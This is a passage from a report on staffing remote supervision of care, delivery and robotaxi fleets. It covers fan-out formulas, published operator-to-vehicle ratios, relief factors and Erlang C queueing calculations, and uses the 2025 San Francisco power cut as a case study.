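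A remote operator cannot lift a fallen resident, pull a blanket out of a robot's wheel or hold someone's hand while they wait for an ambulance. For this reason, remote driving and teleoperation research often has a person on-site. A safety driver sat in every car in the Las Vegas study, and in the Canadian and Japanese laboratories a researcher stood beside each robot, ready to press the emergency stop. These studies therefore did not test remote supervision with nobody nearby.

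Nickerson and Skiena propose a useful measure called communication distance, which extends network delay to include any travel needed to make contact. A vehicle with a working radio has a communication distance of almost zero. If it breaks down in a tunnel, the distance becomes the time another vehicle needs to come back within radio range. If its radio has also failed, someone has to reach it in person.

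The same measure works for a private home. If the robot's battery dies and the nearest helper is a daughter 25 minutes away, its communication distance is 25 minutes, even if the remote centre answers every alert within ten seconds. If the daughter is on holiday, the distance may be several days.

Remote supervision needs a named person nearby who has agreed to come, has a key and knows how to stop and move the robot, plus a second person for when the first is away. Someone who can free a stuck wheel may be unable to lift an adult safely, so there must be a separate arrangement with trained carers or the ambulance service in case the resident falls. Until they arrive, the operator can keep the robot still, talk to the resident and tell the responders what the camera shows.

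### Where on-site supervision is weaker

Care staff, who already face constant interruptions, may not notice that a robot needs help. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) cites earlier research showing that people become more complacent about automation when they have several tasks. A care worker giving out medicines may assume that the robot behind her is working properly. A remote operator with no other duties has more time to check.

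Training is often uneven as well. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) asked 27 people to supervise a simulated robot exploring tunnels and to step in once in each tunnel when they thought it needed help. The 11 novices intervened significantly earlier than the more experienced participants, who gave the robot longer to solve the problem itself.

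The participants worked remotely, but the same difference could easily arise among care staff. An agency worker might push the robot aside as soon as it pauses, while a colleague who knows the robot might let it find another route. Helping early does little harm if the robot is carrying linen, though it wastes staff time. A rule such as waiting 30 seconds unless someone is in danger would make staff respond more consistently. A remote centre also has novices, but it can train and monitor them together because supervising robots is their whole job.

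Care staff who are used to a robot's alerts may also start to dismiss them automatically. Many trains have a pedal or button that the driver must press regularly to show that they are awake. *Multisensor Measurement of Train Driver Mental Fatigue* (2026) reports that drivers can learn to do this automatically, even when they are no longer fully aware of what is happening. An alert would be harder to dismiss without looking if staff had to confirm what was blocking the robot, but it would also take longer to answer.

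Better robots can make both on-site and remote supervisors less prepared to handle problems. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) summarises Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that automation leaves people to watch for the unexpected while eroding the skills they need to deal with it. A care worker who frees a stuck robot once a year will probably have forgotten how. A remote operator who serves hundreds of robots gets more practice, but serious accidents may be rare even at a busy centre.

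A staffed centre can also provide the same cover at night, when care homes have the fewest people on duty, and it may offer a second opinion.

In *Group Decision-Making in Robot Teleoperation* (Nguyen, Fleming and colleagues, 2025), online participants drove two simulated robots and chose the one that responded faster. The researchers then combined the answers of 80 participants in pairs, using the more confident person's answer when the two disagreed. This method was more accurate than the better member of each pair. The participants never spoke to each other, and the analysis reused the same people in 3,160 pairs, so the result is less certain than the number of pairs suggests. It is still a reason for a centre to let operators consult a colleague when they are unsure and the robot can safely wait.

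### Which supervision suits which failure

No trial has compared all three regimes across different failures. The table is therefore a judgement based on what each kind of supervisor can perceive and do. It assumes the robot has already stopped safely if it can.

| Failure | Regime that handles it best | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked path | 24/7 remote supervision if there is a way round; on-site supervision if someone has to move the obstacle | An operator can mark another route without interrupting care staff but cannot move a hoist. |
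| Lost connection | On-site supervision | The centre can notice that the robot's messages have stopped, but only someone nearby can see its condition and move it. |
| Medical emergency | On-site supervision, with 24/7 remote supervision as a backup for someone who lives alone | The person needs physical help, ideally from someone who knows them. An operator can call an ambulance and keep talking to them. |
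| Contact with a person | On-site supervision | The robot has to stop itself, since any human may react too late. Someone there can then free the person and check for injuries. |
| Software fault | 24/7 remote supervision if people need the robot immediately; daily supervision if it can wait | An operator can often restart the software within minutes. A daily check costs less and can reveal a fault that keeps coming back. |

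## How many robots one person can supervise

Remote supervision saves labour only if each operator covers several robots. Fan-out is researchers' term for the number of robots one person can effectively supervise at once. A company can estimate it by measuring how long a robot performs acceptably on its own and how long a person takes to help it when it doesn't. Experiments and simulations have shown that this estimate can be too high in some conditions and too low in others.

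### Neglect time and interaction time

Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* defines neglect time as how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable minimum. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to restore acceptable performance.

Suppose a linen robot runs for 118 minutes and then needs two minutes of help. During the 118 minutes, the operator could give two minutes each to 59 other robots. With the original robot, that makes 60:

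fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1 = 118 / 2 + 1 = 60

Olsen and Goodrich reach the same result from the share of the operator's attention that a robot takes. The linen robot takes two minutes in every 120, or one-sixtieth of the operator's time, and fan-out is the inverse of that share, 60. This version is useful because robot companies often publish the share of time or distance their robots operate without help.

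A robot's neglect time, or how long it can run without human attention, depends partly on when the hospital wants someone to step in. If that is only when the robot stops, it may run for 118 minutes between interventions. If it is also whenever a delivery is running late, the robot may run for only 58 minutes, and the fan-out, the number of robots one person can supervise, falls to 30. Crowded corridors also shorten neglect time, as does distrust, because operators who doubt a robot intervene before they need to.

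A longer neglect time does not increase fan-out if interventions lengthen in proportion. A robot that works for ten hours after ten minutes of instruction has the same fan-out as one that works for an hour after one minute.

### Testing the formula with 18 robots

In *Fan-out* (2004), Olsen and Wood used simulated robots searching a maze for ten targets to measure fan-out, the number of robots one person can control at once. They gave each person 18 robots, more than anyone could use, and counted how many were moving on average. They chose this method because adding robots until the results stopped improving would have taken a great many trials.

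Olsen and Wood paid their early participants, who did not try very hard. They therefore ran races between groups of eight people, with cash prizes, and the fan-out (the number of robots one person can control at once) rose. They used three types of robot, which differed in how they responded to obstacles.

| What the robot does at an obstacle | Robots active on average, 35% obstacles | Robots active on average, 22% obstacles |
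|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Bounces off and keeps trying | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| Plans a way round what it can sense | 5.1 | 9.1 |

The controls were the same for all three types, so if the formula was right, each interaction should have taken the same effort regardless of type. Olsen and Wood found no statistically significant difference. They could not time this effort directly, because most of it happens in the operator's head, so they calculated it from the robots' active time and the fan-out.

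When the maze no longer fitted on the display and people had to scroll, the effort per interaction rose by 25 to 46 per cent, and the fan-out of the planning robots dropped from 5.1 to 4.0. A company may therefore be able to raise its ratio of robots to operators by improving the operators' screens, without changing the robots.

Olsen and Wood think interaction time has at least four parts: looking over all the robots and picking one, recalling what it was doing, working out a solution, and entering the command. Picking and recalling should take longer as the fleet grows. Their results suggest this, since the effort per interaction for the bouncing robots was about 40 per cent higher when people ran four or five of them than when they ran fewer than two. An interaction time measured with five robots could therefore underestimate the time needed in a centre with 50.

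The simulated robots never crashed or fell over, and the longest sessions lasted about two hours. The experiment is good evidence that better navigation lets one person run more robots, but its ratios do not apply to a hospital.

### Robots that wait

In the basic formula, the operator turns to each robot the moment it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time that robots spend waiting. A robot may wait in a queue because the operator is busy with another one (WTQ). It may also wait because the operator has lost track of the situation and hasn't noticed that it needs help (WTSA). Their formulas are:

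WT = sum of all WTQ + sum of all WTSA

FO = NT / (IT(WTI) + WT) + 1

FO is fan-out, NT is neglect time and IT is interaction time. The WTI in brackets is the time the robot waits while the operator understands the scene and decides what to do. Interaction time already includes this wait.

If each linen robot waits three minutes before its two minutes of help, the fan-out falls from 60 to about 25 (118/5 + 1). The next table shows the effects of three possible improvements.

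| Case | Minutes alone | Minutes of waiting | Minutes of help | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No waiting | 118 | 0 | 2 | 60.0 |
| Three minutes of waiting | 118 | 3 | 2 | 24.6 |
| Help takes half as long | 118 | 3 | 1 | 30.5 |
| Waiting takes half as long | 118 | 1.5 | 2 | 34.7 |
| Robot runs twice as long alone | 236 | 3 | 2 | 48.2 |

In this example, a centre gains most from more reliable robots, then from noticing stopped robots sooner, and then from training its operators to free them faster.

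Cummings and Mitchell tested the idea with 12 people, nine of whom had piloting experience. Each supervised four simulated military drones in two half-hour sessions, with one of four levels of help from the software. When they added waiting time to the formula, the predicted number of drones one person could supervise in the busier session fell by 36 to 67 per cent.

Drones waited mostly because the operator had not noticed they were in trouble, which accounted for 63 per cent of waiting time in the calmer session and 72 per cent in the busier one. These waits averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds in the queue.

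Some software made matters worse. One version showed upcoming busy periods and suggested ways to spread the work, but operators using it became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and overlooked drones that needed attention. The 36 per cent drop came with the most automated version, which carried out the main actions unless the operator objected within 30 seconds.

Only three people used each version, so the percentages are rough. Operators also had to spot many of the drones' problems themselves. A delivery robot that sends an alert should spend less time waiting unnoticed, though if it failed silently, the operator would again have to notice the problem.

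The formula counts the time a robot spends waiting as operator time, even though the operator is usually helping another robot during the wait. Waiting also grows with the fleet, so a company that measures three minutes of waiting with ten robots cannot assume three minutes with 25. Cummings and Mitchell present the result as an upper limit, not a forecast.

### When more robots make the results worse

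In *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, Crandall and Cummings (2007) looked for the point at which extra robots stop being useful. Twelve people each ran teams of two, four, six and eight simulated robots. They had eight minutes to fetch objects from a maze, and any robot still inside at the end was lost. To pick up an object, the operator had to find a city on a map of the United States, a task that stood in for studying a camera image.

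In a study by Crandall and Cummings, people collected more objects from a maze with six robots than with two or four, but eight robots brought no further gain. Even the largest teams collected only about three more objects than teams of two, although they fetched them from deeper in the maze. Teams of six and eight also lost more robots. Crandall and Cummings gave one point for each object and subtracted one for each lost robot, and by this score people did best with between four and six robots.

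The best number depends on how much a lost robot matters. If each lost robot had taken five points off the score, smaller teams would have looked better. In a care home, a late bag of linen may matter little, but a robot stuck across a fire door may be serious, so the home might want fewer robots per operator than a warehouse with the same machines.

Operators with eight robots were also less likely to choose the right one to help. Their interactions were about two seconds shorter on average than with two robots, which seems to conflict with Olsen and Wood's finding. The difference may come from the definitions, since Crandall and Cummings treat the time spent choosing a robot separately.

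Neglect time changed far more. People with two robots had time to spare and kept adjusting routes that would probably have worked anyway. Those with eight left the robots alone for much longer. A company that tests two robots per operator could record many interventions that a busier operator would not have made, and underestimate how many robots one person can handle.

This is also why the basic formula gave inconsistent predictions. Its estimate rose with the number of robots in the team that supplied the data, and was in the right range only when that team had six or eight robots. When waiting time was included, the predictions agreed with one another but were too low. None of the four methods Crandall and Cummings compared was consistently accurate. A pilot with close to the intended number of robots per supervisor is therefore safer than a calculation based on data from far fewer robots.

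Mau's (2007) master's thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control*, also used mathematics and simulation to study team size. It found that the largest team one person can manage is never smaller than the basic estimate, the fan-out, and can be larger.

This is because the formula uses averages. Real calls vary in length and come at irregular times, so an operator with 60 linen robots will sometimes be idle and sometimes have robots queuing. The operator can use some of that idle time to help a 61st robot, so the fleet gets more done, but robots may wait longer. Longer waits are acceptable for linen robots, but not for a robot that blocks a corridor whenever it stops.

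The order in which the operator answers calls also matters. Mau proposed a method that ranks tasks so that robots can return to working alone sooner. In a simulated area survey, robots covered ground much faster with this method than when the operator answered calls in order of arrival. A care centre would still have to handle dangerous stops first, even if they took longer to resolve.

### Why a high fan-out can be a poor target

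The easiest way to raise fan-out is to slow the robots down. A slow robot takes longer to reach the next obstacle, so it needs help less often. When Olsen and Wood cut the speed of their bouncing robots to a fifth, fan-out rose from 1.6 to 4.4. A manager could therefore meet a target for robots per operator by slowing the robots, but deliveries such as linen would arrive later.

Whetten, Goodrich and Guo studied operators sharing robots in *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*. Sixteen people worked alone and 32 worked in pairs. They guided simulated robots that searched buildings for bombs, and half of them also had robots that cleared mines outdoors.

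In the bombs-only version, each member of a pair ran 2.2 robots on average, compared with 3.5 for someone working alone. A pair found about seven bombs in 20 minutes, and a single operator found five. The difference per person was not statistically significant. In the harder version, people in pairs answered 42 per cent more of a simulated commander's questions than people working alone, and reported 27 per cent less time pressure.

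The second operator did not always add much. Pairs found only about 30 mines, compared with 28 for one person working alone, because the last mines were scattered and hard to find. Pairs found more when one partner concentrated on the mine-clearing robots. A centre with several kinds of robot might likewise assign each operator one kind, although fewer operators could then cover for one another.

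Whetten and colleagues simulated what operators could do with spare time. Each robot's performance rose while an operator attended to it and declined while it was alone. An operator with spare time could return to a robot before its performance reached the minimum. The fleet performed best when operators kept about half of their capacity free. Two operators with five robots each outperformed one operator with ten, even after the researchers deducted 20 per cent for coordination.

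The figure of one half comes from the model's assumptions and does not show how many staff are needed in practice. The comparison also compares paying two people with paying one. Attending to a robot early helps only if its performance declines gradually, as when it becomes less certain of its position. A linen robot that either drives normally or stands still gains nothing from a visit while it is driving. For such a robot, spare capacity is useful because someone is free to help when it stops.

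### Why average workload misleads

At the calculated maximum of 60 robots, the operator has no free time, because giving each robot two minutes of help every two hours takes all 120 minutes. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people performed much worse once they were busy for more than 70 per cent of the time. At 70 per cent, one person could cover 42 of these robots, before any allowance for waiting.

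Even a low average can hide long waits. Qiao, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Reverse to Advance*, published a workload estimate in July for robots that practise tasks such as fitting a disk over a rod. The robot does the task, then undoes it to set up the next attempt. If it fails to restore the scene, it stops and a person puts things right. The researchers timed one robot on each of four tasks and calculated how busy a single operator would be with N of them:

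share of time busy = N × intervention time / running time

The test-tube robot needed 42 seconds of help in 1,365 seconds of running, so ten would occupy the operator for 30.8 per cent of the time. The disk robot needed 21 seconds in 2,472, so ten would occupy the operator for 8.5 per cent of the time. The other two tasks fall in between. Applied to the same measurements, the basic fan-out formula gives a limit of about 34 test-tube robots or 119 disk robots per operator, but nobody ran even ten at once.

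Qiao and colleagues point out that these averages do not limit how many alerts arrive together or how long a robot waits. If ten test-tube robots failed independently, two or more would need help at once nearly 4 per cent of the time, or about 50 minutes in a day of continuous work.

Failures with a common cause are worse because several robots need help at once. Ten of the linen robots would keep an operator busy for only a sixth of the time on average, but if a lift breaks down and all ten stop in front of it, the last one waits 18 minutes for help. One such morning barely changes the monthly average, even though the centre is badly short of staff for those 18 minutes. To know whether its ratio of robots to operators is safe, a company needs to record the longest waits and the highest number of robots that called at once, as well as the average.

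### Waymo's staffing and delays

The clearest figures from a large fleet come from robotaxis. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or roughly one agent for every 43 vehicles.

An outsider calculated this ratio by division, and Waymo does not publish it. Seven companies described their remote assistance to a US senator in early 2026. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) gave no ratio for Aurora's driverless lorries, and Waymo treated its operator-to-vehicle ratios as confidential in its reply.

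Counting parked vehicles overstates the ratio of vehicles to agents. Waymo's fleet drives over four million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles every hour. If a moving vehicle averages 20 miles an hour, around 1,200 are moving at a typical moment, or 17 for each agent. The 70 agents also do more than help vehicles past obstacles. Some check whether a car is clean or empty, and a specialist team in the United States deals with collisions and the police.

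The count leaves out the people who work on the vehicles. Waymo's reply mentions mechanics, depot staff, security guards and the service workers who prepare cars for passengers. A hospital that applied the 1 to 43 ratio to its robots would also have to count the porters and nurses who load, clean and rescue them.

Waymo can work with so few agents partly because the agents do not watch the vehicles. An agent answers one request, usually within seconds, and returns to a pool to wait for the next from any vehicle. The vehicles also send requests early, and Waymo told the senator that they resolve the vast majority themselves before an agent answers, so most waits do not affect their performance. In the fan-out formulas, a robot that needs help is already performing badly, so they do not cover this case.

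Waymo reports a median one-way network delay of about 150 milliseconds to its American centres and 250 to those in the Philippines. A message and its answer therefore spend 0.3 to 0.5 seconds in transit, a small part of a response that takes several seconds. May Mobility reports a delay of 100 to 140 milliseconds for its single centre in Michigan. These are typical values and don't measure the worst delays on a crowded mobile network.

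Zoox says in its reply that it tracks how busy its operators are and, when necessary, calls in more of them, passes requests to another centre or offers fewer robotaxis. A hospital's robot supplier could likewise hold back linen trips when its operators fall behind.

### Starship, Serve and Coco

Makers of street delivery robots publish fleet sizes more readily than staffing levels. Starship Technologies' *Autonomous delivery moves into the mainstream* (2026) reports a fleet of more than 3,000 robots and over 125,000 road crossings a day. Retail Tech Innovation Hub's *Starship Technologies lays claim to ten million autonomous deliveries* reports the company's claim that its robots operate "without active human supervision". This may mean only that nobody watches the robots continuously, and operators may still answer requests.

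The number of operators needed depends on how often the robots need help. If one crossing in a hundred required ten seconds of help, Starship's operators would spend a combined three and a half hours or so a day on crossings, rising to about 35 hours if it were one in ten. In the newsletter article *The Salary Hiding Inside the Robot*, Jaimin (2026) notes that neither Starship nor its American competitor Serve Robotics discloses how often a remote worker steps in.

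Fleet size is also a poor basis for calculating Serve's ratio of robots to supervisors. Serve Robotics (2026) reported 2,000 deployed robots at the end of 2025, while Jaimin quotes a company figure of 812 robots out delivering on an average day. The two figures may not cover the same period, but counting all deployed robots would give about two and a half times as many robots per supervisor as counting only those at work.

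Sacra's *One Operator Manages Many Robots*, a page of research for investors, quotes Starship as saying that its fleet runs autonomously more than 99 per cent of the time. If operators are busy for the remaining 1 per cent, one person could supervise at most about 100 robots. The page also gives Serve's target, which is for operators to drive less than 5 per cent of its miles. That would mean a ceiling of about 20 robots per person if 5 per cent of miles took 5 per cent of the time. The real ceiling would probably be lower, since a person steering past an obstacle tends to go slowly.

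Operators at Coco, another American delivery company, each supervise several robots through an interface like a video game, according to Sacra. They can take control in under 300 milliseconds, not counting the time they need to understand the scene.

The next table compares these figures with ratios from earlier sections.

| Operation | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, February 2026 | 1 to 43 | All remote agents on duty and the whole fleet, including parked vehicles but no field staff |
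| Baemin in Gangnam, December 2026 | 1 to more than 20 | One remote operator and the whole fleet, of which perhaps three to six robots are moving |
| A delivery centre in *Navigating the Last Mile* | 1 to 7 | One person who looks after the robots and answers their alerts in turn |
| The laboratory in *HELP* | 2 to 12 | A Teleoperator and a Floor Operator, with all the robots close together |
| Cognicept, about 2019 | 1 to 300–500 | The chief executive's estimate of how many robots would fill one person's time |
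| Starship, from Sacra | At most about 1 to 100 | A ceiling calculated from the share of time without help |
| Serve, from Sacra | At most about 1 to 20 | A ceiling calculated from a target for miles without remote driving |

The highest figures in the table are calculations or forecasts. The highest ratios from working fleets are based on every vehicle the company owns, whether or not it is moving.

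### Technicians who watch patients by video

Video monitoring of hospital patients is closer to care robotics than robotaxi support is. In some hospitals, a technician watches several patients at once by video, often because the patients are confused or likely to fall. If a patient starts to climb out of bed, the technician speaks to them through a loudspeaker or calls a nurse.

The fan-out formula does not suit continuous patient monitoring, because a patient sends no alert and may get up at any moment, so there is no safe neglect time. The number of patients one person can watch depends on how many camera views that person can follow and how quickly a nurse can reach the bed. A care home that wants a remote operator to notice falls through a robot's camera should plan for continuous watching, even if the same operator could answer alerts from dozens of robots carrying linen.

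## From a ratio to a rota: calculating staff for day-and-night cover

Fan-out and ratios such as one operator to 29 robots describe a single moment, but operators go home at the end of a shift, fall ill and take holidays. A company therefore has to work out how many operators must be on duty, and then how many employees it needs to keep that many on duty. Jails face the same problem. The jail staffing workbook from the National Institute of Corrections, part of the US Department of Justice, includes an appendix on the "myth" of staff-to-inmate ratios and a formula based on the hours employees actually work.

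### The relief factor

The relief factor is the number of full-time equivalents (FTEs) needed to keep one post filled. A post that someone fills day and night takes 8,760 hours a year. An employee on a 40-hour week has 2,080 paid hours. If holidays, sickness and training take up 300 of them, 1,780 remain:

relief factor = 8,760 / (2,080 − 300) = 4.9

With four employees, the post would be empty for about 1,640 hours a year, or more than 31 hours a week, and the company would have to fill those hours with overtime or agency staff.

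Emergency call centres use the same method. A workbook from APCO (2005), an association of public safety communications officials, starts with an employee's 2,080 annual hours and subtracts 144 for holidays, 37 for sickness and 219 for meals and breaks, leaving 1,680. At that rate, five consoles open around the clock require 26 FTE, or 5.2 each. APCO adds 15 per cent for staff turnover, which brings the total to 30, or six per console. Its current online worksheet, *Estimate Staffing For Coverage Positions*, follows the same steps.

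Longer working hours lower the factor. A fire service presentation from TFCA describes crews on duty for 48 hours in every six days, or 2,920 hours a year. After leave, each firefighter supplies about 2,423 hours, so one post needs only 3.6 people. A robot company could not safely copy this, because its operators have to concentrate on a screen whenever a robot calls for help.

### Erlang C

The relief factor converts posts into employees but does not show how many posts a centre needs. When robots call at random, companies can calculate this with Erlang C, a queueing formula named after the Danish engineer A. K. Erlang, who studied telephone exchanges in the early twentieth century. It has four inputs: the number of requests per hour (λ), the average time an operator spends on each (s, in hours), the number of operators on duty (c) and the longest acceptable wait (t, also in hours). The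 first two give the workload, which is the average number of operators busy at any moment:

a = λ × s

The chance that a robot has to wait at all is:

P(wait) = X / (1 + a + a²/2! + … + a^(c−1)/(c−1)! + X)

where X = (a^c / c!) × c / (c − a)

The share of requests that operators answer within the time t is:

share answered in time = 1 − P(wait) × e^(−(c − a) × t / s)

The number of operators must exceed the workload, or the queue grows without end. The formula also assumes that robots call independently of one another at a steady average rate, that the time each request takes follows an exponential distribution, and that operators take requests in order.

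Suppose 200 robots each need help once every two hours and each request takes two minutes to handle. The centre receives 100 requests an hour, which is 200 minutes of work, enough to keep 3.3 operators fully occupied. With seven operators on duty, about 6 per cent of requests arrive when all of them are busy. Roughly four in ten of those requests wait longer than 30 seconds, so 2.5 per cent of all requests miss a 30-second target.

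| Operators on duty | Answered within 30 seconds | Average wait | Share of time busy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 44% | 118 seconds | 83% |
| 5 | 78% | 24 seconds | 67% |
| 6 | 92% | 7 seconds | 56% |
| 7 | 98% | 2 seconds | 48% |
| 8 | 99% | Under 1 second | 42% |

Six operators are too few to answer 95 per cent of requests within 30 seconds. The centre needs seven, or one for every 29 robots. Multiplying the seven posts by the relief factor gives about 34 FTE, or 0.17 per robot.

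The seven operators spend about half their time waiting for a call. APCO warns emergency centres against removing staff to reduce such waiting, because staff who are always busy cannot absorb a sudden rush. It suggests that staff should be busy about 80 per cent of the time in large centres and 60 to 70 per cent in small ones. More staff quit when they are busy over 90 per cent of the time. A centre that planned for 65 per cent would divide 3.3 by 0.65 and get 5.1 operators. With five operators, more than a fifth of requests would miss the 30-second target, so planners still need to calculate waiting times.

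Losing one person also lengthens waits more in a small team. In APCO's examples, every centre starts with an average wait of 30 seconds. Losing one member raises it to 83 seconds in a team of ten, but only to 50 seconds in a team of 50.

If lunch deliveries doubled the robots' requests for long enough, seven operators would answer only about one in five within 30 seconds, and the average wait would exceed five minutes. The centre would need 11 people for that period, so it should repeat the calculation for each part of the day. It may also need fewer staff at night if the robots are less active then.

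### One home with four robots

A care home with four of the same robots receives two requests an hour, which together take up four minutes of an operator's time. If the home runs its own centre, one operator answers about 95 per cent of requests within 30 seconds. Staffing that single seat still takes 4.9 FTE, or 1.2 per robot, about seven times the figure for the large centre.

The next table applies the same assumptions to other fleet sizes.

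| Robots | Operators on duty | Robots per operator | FTE per robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 2 | 10 | 0.49 |
| 50 | 3 | 17 | 0.30 |
| 200 | 7 | 29 | 0.17 |
| 1,000 | 22 | 45 | 0.11 |

Most of the reduction in staff per robot comes with the first few dozen robots. A supplier that serves a dozen homes from one centre already needs about three-quarters fewer staff per robot than homes that each run their own.

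A home that cannot share a centre can use its care staff instead or accept gaps at night. Staffing one operator post from 8 a.m. to 8 p.m. every day takes about 2.5 FTE. That is still 0.6 FTE per robot, and it leaves the robots without an operator for the other 12 hours.

### When all the robots call at once

A network failure or a faulty software update can stop every robot in a fleet. If all 200 robots need help at the same time, they create 400 minutes of work, which seven operators need about 57 minutes to clear. The average robot waits nearly half an hour. To finish within five minutes, the centre would need 80 operators.

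The small home wastes the most labour on an ordinary night, but it is the least exposed to a failure that affects everyone, because its single operator can help all four robots in eight minutes. A home that joins a shared centre should therefore ask how the supplier decides whose robots to help first.

Operators cannot make up for the shortage by handling several requests at once. Colley and colleagues built a simulator that could send up to seven requests together, but they used no more than four because pilot tests showed that four were already highly demanding.

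*Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2019) calculates how many people a remote centre for driverless vehicles needs when requests arrive in batches. In the paper's model, a vehicle that becomes uncertain sends its situation to the centre, where software simulates several things that might happen next. Different operators advise on these possibilities at the same time, so one vehicle creates work for many people.

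Daw and colleagues found that staff numbers grow more slowly than the rate of requests but in direct proportion to the size of the batches. Drivers in the Los Angeles area cover about 2.1 times as many miles a year as those in the Minneapolis area, but in the model Los Angeles needs only about 1.8 times as many operators. The results still favour remote support over a safety driver in every car, since a fleet of 1,000 taxis required no more operators than vehicles even with batches of 500 tasks. The exact numbers are dated because they rest on test data from 2018 and an average of one minute per task.

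Their approximation for smaller batches shows what happens to the 200 robots if they call in groups, perhaps because several queue at the same broken lift:

operators ≈ average workload + z × standard deviation of the workload

With z at 1.645, the workload exceeds the number of operators about 5 per cent of the time. If the robots call one by one, the standard deviation is 1.8 and the centre needs 3.3 + 1.645 × 1.8 = 6.3 operators, which rounds up to seven. If the same 100 requests an hour arrive in groups of ten, the average workload is still 3.3, but the standard deviation rises to 4.3 and the centre needs 11 operators. The method is rough for a centre this small, but it shows why Daw and colleagues warn that a company will always have too few staff if it treats batches as a higher rate of single requests.

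*Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) considers a much larger failure. It cites Goodall's estimate that 19,072 remote operators working in shifts could support all driving in the United States. Goodall assumed that each vehicle needs five minutes of help once every 397 hours. If an emergency made 147,000 vehicles call for help at the same time, each operator would have almost eight vehicles to handle, even if everyone off duty came in.

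### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote agent and wait for the answer before crossing. Waymo (2026) described the day in a filing to California's regulator.

From about noon, Waymo's cars handled unlit traffic lights without notable trouble. At about 5 p.m. requests rose well above normal and agents took longer to answer, so some cars waited at junctions and added to the congestion. According to Fortune (2025), some stopped in the middle of junctions and other drivers had to swerve around them. Waymo suspended the service at about 5.55 p.m. and sent cars to park or return to their depots.

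Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars entered the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer in which, under the regulator's definition, a car could not proceed without help. More than 96 per cent of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and in the rest people had to collect the car. Waymo points out that ordinary traffic, rather than dark signals, caused some of the stops.

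City officials described the consequences in more detail at a hearing in March 2026. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports at least 63 manual retrievals and says that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. It also reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but this seems to be a count of stops rather than cars, since many of the 829 cars stopped more than once.

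The telephone line for emergency services was overloaded too. The Voice of San Francisco reported that the city's emergency department called it 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold. A centre that bases its staffing only on the robots' requests may have nobody free to answer calls from people the robots are obstructing.

A single burst of requests would probably not have caused such long delays. If all 829 cars had requested help at once and each answer had taken 30 seconds, the 70 or so agents Waymo later reported having on duty worldwide could have cleared the queue in about six minutes. But those agents also served other cities, and the cars kept meeting new dark signals. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says they crossed more than 7,000 that day, an average of at least eight for each car in the area. A car that had just been helped could therefore be back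 in the queue a few streets later.

A commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law and policy, noted that some robotaxis were also blocking others, so an agent might have had to free one car before another could move. Erlang C leaves out this effect because it assumes the time each request takes is independent of the rest of the queue.

Some proposals for avoiding a repeat call for more staff in reserve. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Missy Cummings, who helped develop the fan-out formula that includes waiting time, called for backup remote operations. Bilal Mahmood, the city supervisor who called the hearing, wanted Waymo to be able to expand its workforce quickly in an emergency.

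Waymo has concentrated on reducing requests. It can now mark a whole area as without power so that cars there send fewer requests, and a sudden rise in requests about dark traffic signals sets off an internal alert. CPUC (2026), the state's public utilities regulator, reports that Waymo also submitted information on rider safety during disruptions after the regulator's staff asked for it.

For a care-robot company, reducing requests looks like the better first step. A reserve of 73 extra operators for the 200 robots would be idle almost all year, and people at home could not log in within five minutes. One operator could instead mark the broken lift on the map and hold every robot on its own floor. The company would still need some reserve staff for unforeseen failures.

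Like Waymo, the Chinese company Baidu has had a robotaxi failure. *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that more than 100 of Baidu's cars stopped in one evening because of what police called a system malfunction. One passenger saw an on-screen message that staff would arrive in five minutes, but nobody came, and the passenger eventually got out unaided. Because the cars themselves had failed, quick answers from a remote centre would not have been enough.

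Published accounts of a similar outage in a hospital or delivery fleet are hard to find. The closest case is in OECD's *Critical Vulnerabilities in Hospital Robots Expose Patient Safety and Privacy Risks* (2022), which records five security flaws in TUG hospital robots that could have let attackers disrupt medicine deliveries. Researchers discovered the flaws in time, and updates fixed them. Robots that share software can still share a fault, so a hospital should have enough people to carry urgent medicines if every robot stops.

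### What the formula leaves out

Erlang C counts only operators at their screens and ready to answer. The relief factor of 4.9 also excludes meals and breaks. If these take 219 hours a year, as in APCO's example, each employee supplies 1,561 hours and a post needs 5.6 FTE. A centre with only one operator on duty needs someone else ready to take over during every break.

Supervisors and engineers also need relief. APCO lists the shift supervisor as a typical post that someone must fill however many calls come in. The next table adds one supervisor and one engineer, on duty at all hours, to the seven operators, and then adds APCO's 15 per cent for turnover.

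| What the centre includes | Total FTE |
|---|---|
| Seven operators, with a relief factor of 4.9 | 34 |
| The same operators, with cover for breaks | 39 |
| One supervisor and one engineer always on duty | 51 |
| Extra staff to allow for turnover | 58 |

The total is 0.29 FTE per robot, almost 70 per cent higher than the first estimate. A real centre might need fewer staff if an engineer were on call at home overnight or a supervisor also answered requests. But the table shows why a company should ask what a quoted staffing figure includes.

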